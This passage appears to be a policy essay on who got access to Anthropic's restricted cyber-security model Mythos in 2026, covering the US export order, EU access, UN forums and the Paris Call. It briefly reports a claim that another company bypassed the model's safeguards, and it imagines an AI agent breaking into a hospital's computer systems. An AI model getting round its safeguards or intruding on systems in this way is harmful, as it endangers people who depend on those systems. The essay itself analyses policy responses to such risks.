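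*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by mid-May without getting access to the model, while OpenAI was offering the EU its own cyber security model. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the article, suggested that Anthropic might be choosing the testers it trusted most, since the British institute had a proven record and the EU's AI Office did not. If so, this is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it gives access last to the states least able to protect themselves.

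Over the next five months, access changed repeatedly:

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | Anthropic proposes about 70 more organisations, and the White House objects | The White House, by pressure |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after weeks of work with the US government |
| 9 June | Mythos 5, a newer model, goes to selected partners, and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public | Anthropic |
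| 12 June | An export order bars all foreign nationals from both models | The US Commerce Department |
| 26 June | Selected American organisations regain Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department |
| 30 June | The order ends, and Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day | The Commerce Department |
| 10 September | The EU confirms that its cyber security agency, ENISA, has Mythos 5 | Anthropic, with an unclear American role |
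| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access | Anthropic |

A list that the Financial Times obtained, repeated in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, names 14 foreign countries included in the June expansion, all on good terms with Washington. They include France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) notes that most of the new organisations provide critical infrastructure to many other countries, so the benefits should spread further than the list suggests. Software written for a single country's hospitals or tax office would probably still go unchecked.

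ENISA's experience shows that an offer of access can take months to fulfil. Anthropic made the offer around the end of May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The agency received Mythos 5 three months after other partners, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that it still had no access to the next version, 5.1, for the time being. On 2 June, Anthropic had expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By that estimate, ENISA had roughly three to nine months with the tool before such models became common.

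### Company or government

Anthropic chose to restrict access to Mythos in April. It was discussing the model with American officials, but no law required it to hold the model back. The White House then resisted Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access because of concerns about computing power and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. There is no public sign of a legal order at that stage.

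On 12 June the US government acted alone, issuing an export control order that covered even foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an official who said that another company had claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. After weeks of negotiating with Anthropic, the EU lost its offer within days.

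So the company and the government shared the choice, but the government could overrule the company when they disagreed. That changes what other states can reasonably say to Washington. In April, American officials could have told them to take their complaints to Anthropic. After 12 June they could not, because the government had itself barred foreigners from a defensive tool, and it is responsible for its own order whether or not it is also responsible for what private firms do.

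The settlement at the end of June also increased Washington's information advantage over other governments. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious misuse and advance copies of its reports on attackers. It made no similar promise to foreign governments, though it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination.

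### Washington's reasons for refusing

The danger of misuse was a good reason to restrict access to Mythos, but not to restrict it by nationality. A method of bypassing safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a German hospital's security team is no more likely to attack hospitals than an American team. Anthropic also says it repeated the reported demonstration with eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could do the same. The company had a commercial interest in this result, but the government has published no evidence against it.

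The official who spoke to Axios also said the models should stay locked down until the government had secured its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A state may reasonably put its own citizens first for a short time, especially if not everyone can get help at once. This argument weakens if the delay lasts for months. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies also does nothing to prepare the United States for a shared crisis, such as a global financial crash.

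Computing power is limited, so not everyone can get access at once, but the order could depend on how much damage an attack would do. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Ranking by the number of people affected is better than ranking by nationality, though it favours large software companies. An attack on Sierra Leone's whole power grid would rank far lower, because the country has fewer than ten million people.

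American officials may have another motive, which they are unlikely to state. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A government that breaks into foreign computers benefits when the owners don't know about the flaws in them. This might explain a refusal to give Mythos to China or Russia, and most people would not expect a state to arm its enemies. But it doesn't justify withholding patches for software that Americans also use.

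At the G7 summit in Evian in mid-June, leaders discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from restrictions on access to cutting-edge US AI models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). President Macron of France argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI telling the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine".

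Macron's argument appeals to American self-interest, so it may work better than an appeal to duty. But it works only for countries that buy a lot of American technology. A list of trusted partners would help France and Japan, but might leave poorer countries worse off if attackers turned to unsecured systems.

### Forums open to every state

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 to include everyone in AI governance. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and review existing research.

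Nearly 4,000 people took part in the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres told them that every country had a seat at the table for the first time. He called for common safety baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Estonia's ambassador, one of the two chairs, described the more modest aim of understanding differences and finding areas of agreement. A holder state could attend every session without disclosing anything about its companies' models.

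Guterres drew three warnings from the Panel's first, preliminary report: AI is advancing faster than institutions can adapt; a few companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent; and AI-made lies can now persuade people as well as the truth can. The second warning supports the claim that states without advanced AI should have a say, since Guterres added that most nations had played no part in decisions that will shape their future.

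The Panel gives a ministry without AI experts a source of information that neither Washington nor a company controls. However, holder states do not have to show the Panel anything, so it will usually learn about a secret model when everybody else does. A yearly report is also too slow to serve as a warning. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the most advanced models, so a capability the Panel missed in one report could be in a model anyone can download well before the next report.

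The UN's plans for practical help are more relevant to protection. More than 20 countries have nominated centres for a network that would train people and share expertise, and Guterres said he would propose a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power. The network and the fund could help a small country install patches and run its own defensive tools. They would depend on voluntary contributions, and Guterres compared public spending on AI in developing countries to "a rounding error" beside private investment.

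On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Real oversight would require the states with the most advanced AI to let outsiders see test results or the models themselves. His call does not oblige them to do this, because a secretary-general can only propose rules. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

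A year may be enough to agree on a treaty requiring governments to notify each other of AI incidents. The treaty could be short, and governments adopted a similar one for nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. Independent oversight would probably take much longer, because governments would have to choose inspectors, decide which models the inspectors could examine, and protect companies' secrets. The two leading powers have not even published a definition of an AI incident.

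### The Paris Call

Macron gathered a smaller group on 9 November, when governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The published lists of signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six of these governments, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

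Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", consistent with existing arrangements. A company that already works with British or American testers could probably keep this promise without changing anything. The promise to be able to shut a model down is firmer because it covers training and internal use, which outsiders usually cannot see.

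The Call's signatories say that rapid alert systems are essential, but for serious incidents they only "recognize the value" of better reporting and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Call sets no deadline or threshold for alerts and does not specify who must alert whom. If a signatory company's AI agent broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Bahrain, the country's government could not tell from the Call alone when to expect an alert.

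The signatories of the Call agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, which is the closest it comes to requiring disclosure. Among the governments, this matters most for Britain, whose testers know more about unreleased models than any other signatory's. But each government can still decide what counts as sensitive, and findings about a secret American model almost certainly would. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

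A more basic weakness is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed but the US government, which has jurisdiction over them, did not. The export order in June showed that Washington can stop a company from honoring an offer to Europe, and it could block a safety alert in the same way. A short American promise not to block such alerts might do more for other states' claims than several new company pledges.

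### American objections and Chinese offers

The United States opposes global rules more openly than any other state with the most advanced AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Chatham House says the administration prefers bilateral partnerships and fears that regulation could stifle innovation and reduce the US lead over China.

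The American objection to global rules has some merit, but it doesn't apply to a short warning that tells everyone to take precautions. UN negotiations are slow, and a body open to all states would include some that sponsor hacking, so it would be a bad place to share details of an unrepaired flaw. Rules might also bind a country with a free press more tightly than one that can hide violations. Still, the objection sounds odd to foreigners after June, when one American department used a letter to remove two models from users everywhere.

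China offers wider sharing of AI. Its government has backed a larger UN role since 2023 and was among the countries that agreed in July to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. A small state can also use Chinese open-weight models to defend its networks without a foreign government's permission, which was a considerable attraction after the American cut-off in June.

Publishing weights does more to meet the claim to protection than the other two claims. It gives no advance notice of a dangerous capability, and attackers get the same tool as defenders. China's public offer does not commit it to disclose unreleased models, accidents at its companies or what its security services know. Smaller members of the new organisation might gain a say over training programmes and standards, but it is hard to imagine them stopping a Chinese release. China also benefits when other countries build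 their systems on its models, just as the United States does when they buy American ones.

European governments are trying to depend less on foreign AI. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reports that the American order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears. The European Commission has planned large computing centres, called gigafactories, and proposed laws to support European cloud, chip and AI companies, but these will take years to produce results. Chatham House suggests that middle powers use the UN Dialogue to organise among themselves, for example to build AI with limited resources and prepare for a shared crisis. This would make them less helpless in a crisis, though it would not get them an early warning from Washington.

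### If two leaders manage AI for themselves

Before meeting Xi Jinping in October 2025, President Trump announced that "the G2" would be convening. Other governments have reason to worry about the phrase, because the two leaders could agree to report only incidents that affect each other, keep the most useful defensive models for themselves and their friends, and treat everyone else mainly as customers. This could happen without a conspiracy, since officials under pressure naturally respond to the government they talk to most.

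Smaller states can benefit from a deal that leaves them out. The hotline between Washington and Moscow made nuclear war a little less likely for everybody, including countries that could not use it. A channel that stops the United States and China from mistaking an AI accident for an attack would do the same. But if an AI agent gets into the network of a hospital in Nairobi, the hospital needs to know, and an explanation sent only to Beijing does not help it.

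In the 1960s the two superpowers drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, but other states won promises of civilian nuclear technology and disarmament talks in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Many of these states complain that the nuclear powers have neglected the disarmament promise, and they can cite the treaty's text to support their complaint.

Some states also have something to trade in negotiations over AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories. The EU can set conditions for selling AI to some 450 million people, and since August the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models on the EU market and fine companies that refuse. But cutting off chip machines would also hurt the Netherlands, and a developer can avoid some European rules by not offering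 a model there. Poorer countries have less to bargain with, so they need either the help of middle powers or promises that apply to everyone.

The easiest promise for the United States and China to make would be to pass on warnings. Each could agree that if a message on their channel concerns a danger in a third country, it will alert that country's computer emergency team within a day. Most countries already have such a team and are used to exchanging warnings about ordinary hacking. Neither government would have to share a model, accept inspectors or give anyone a veto.
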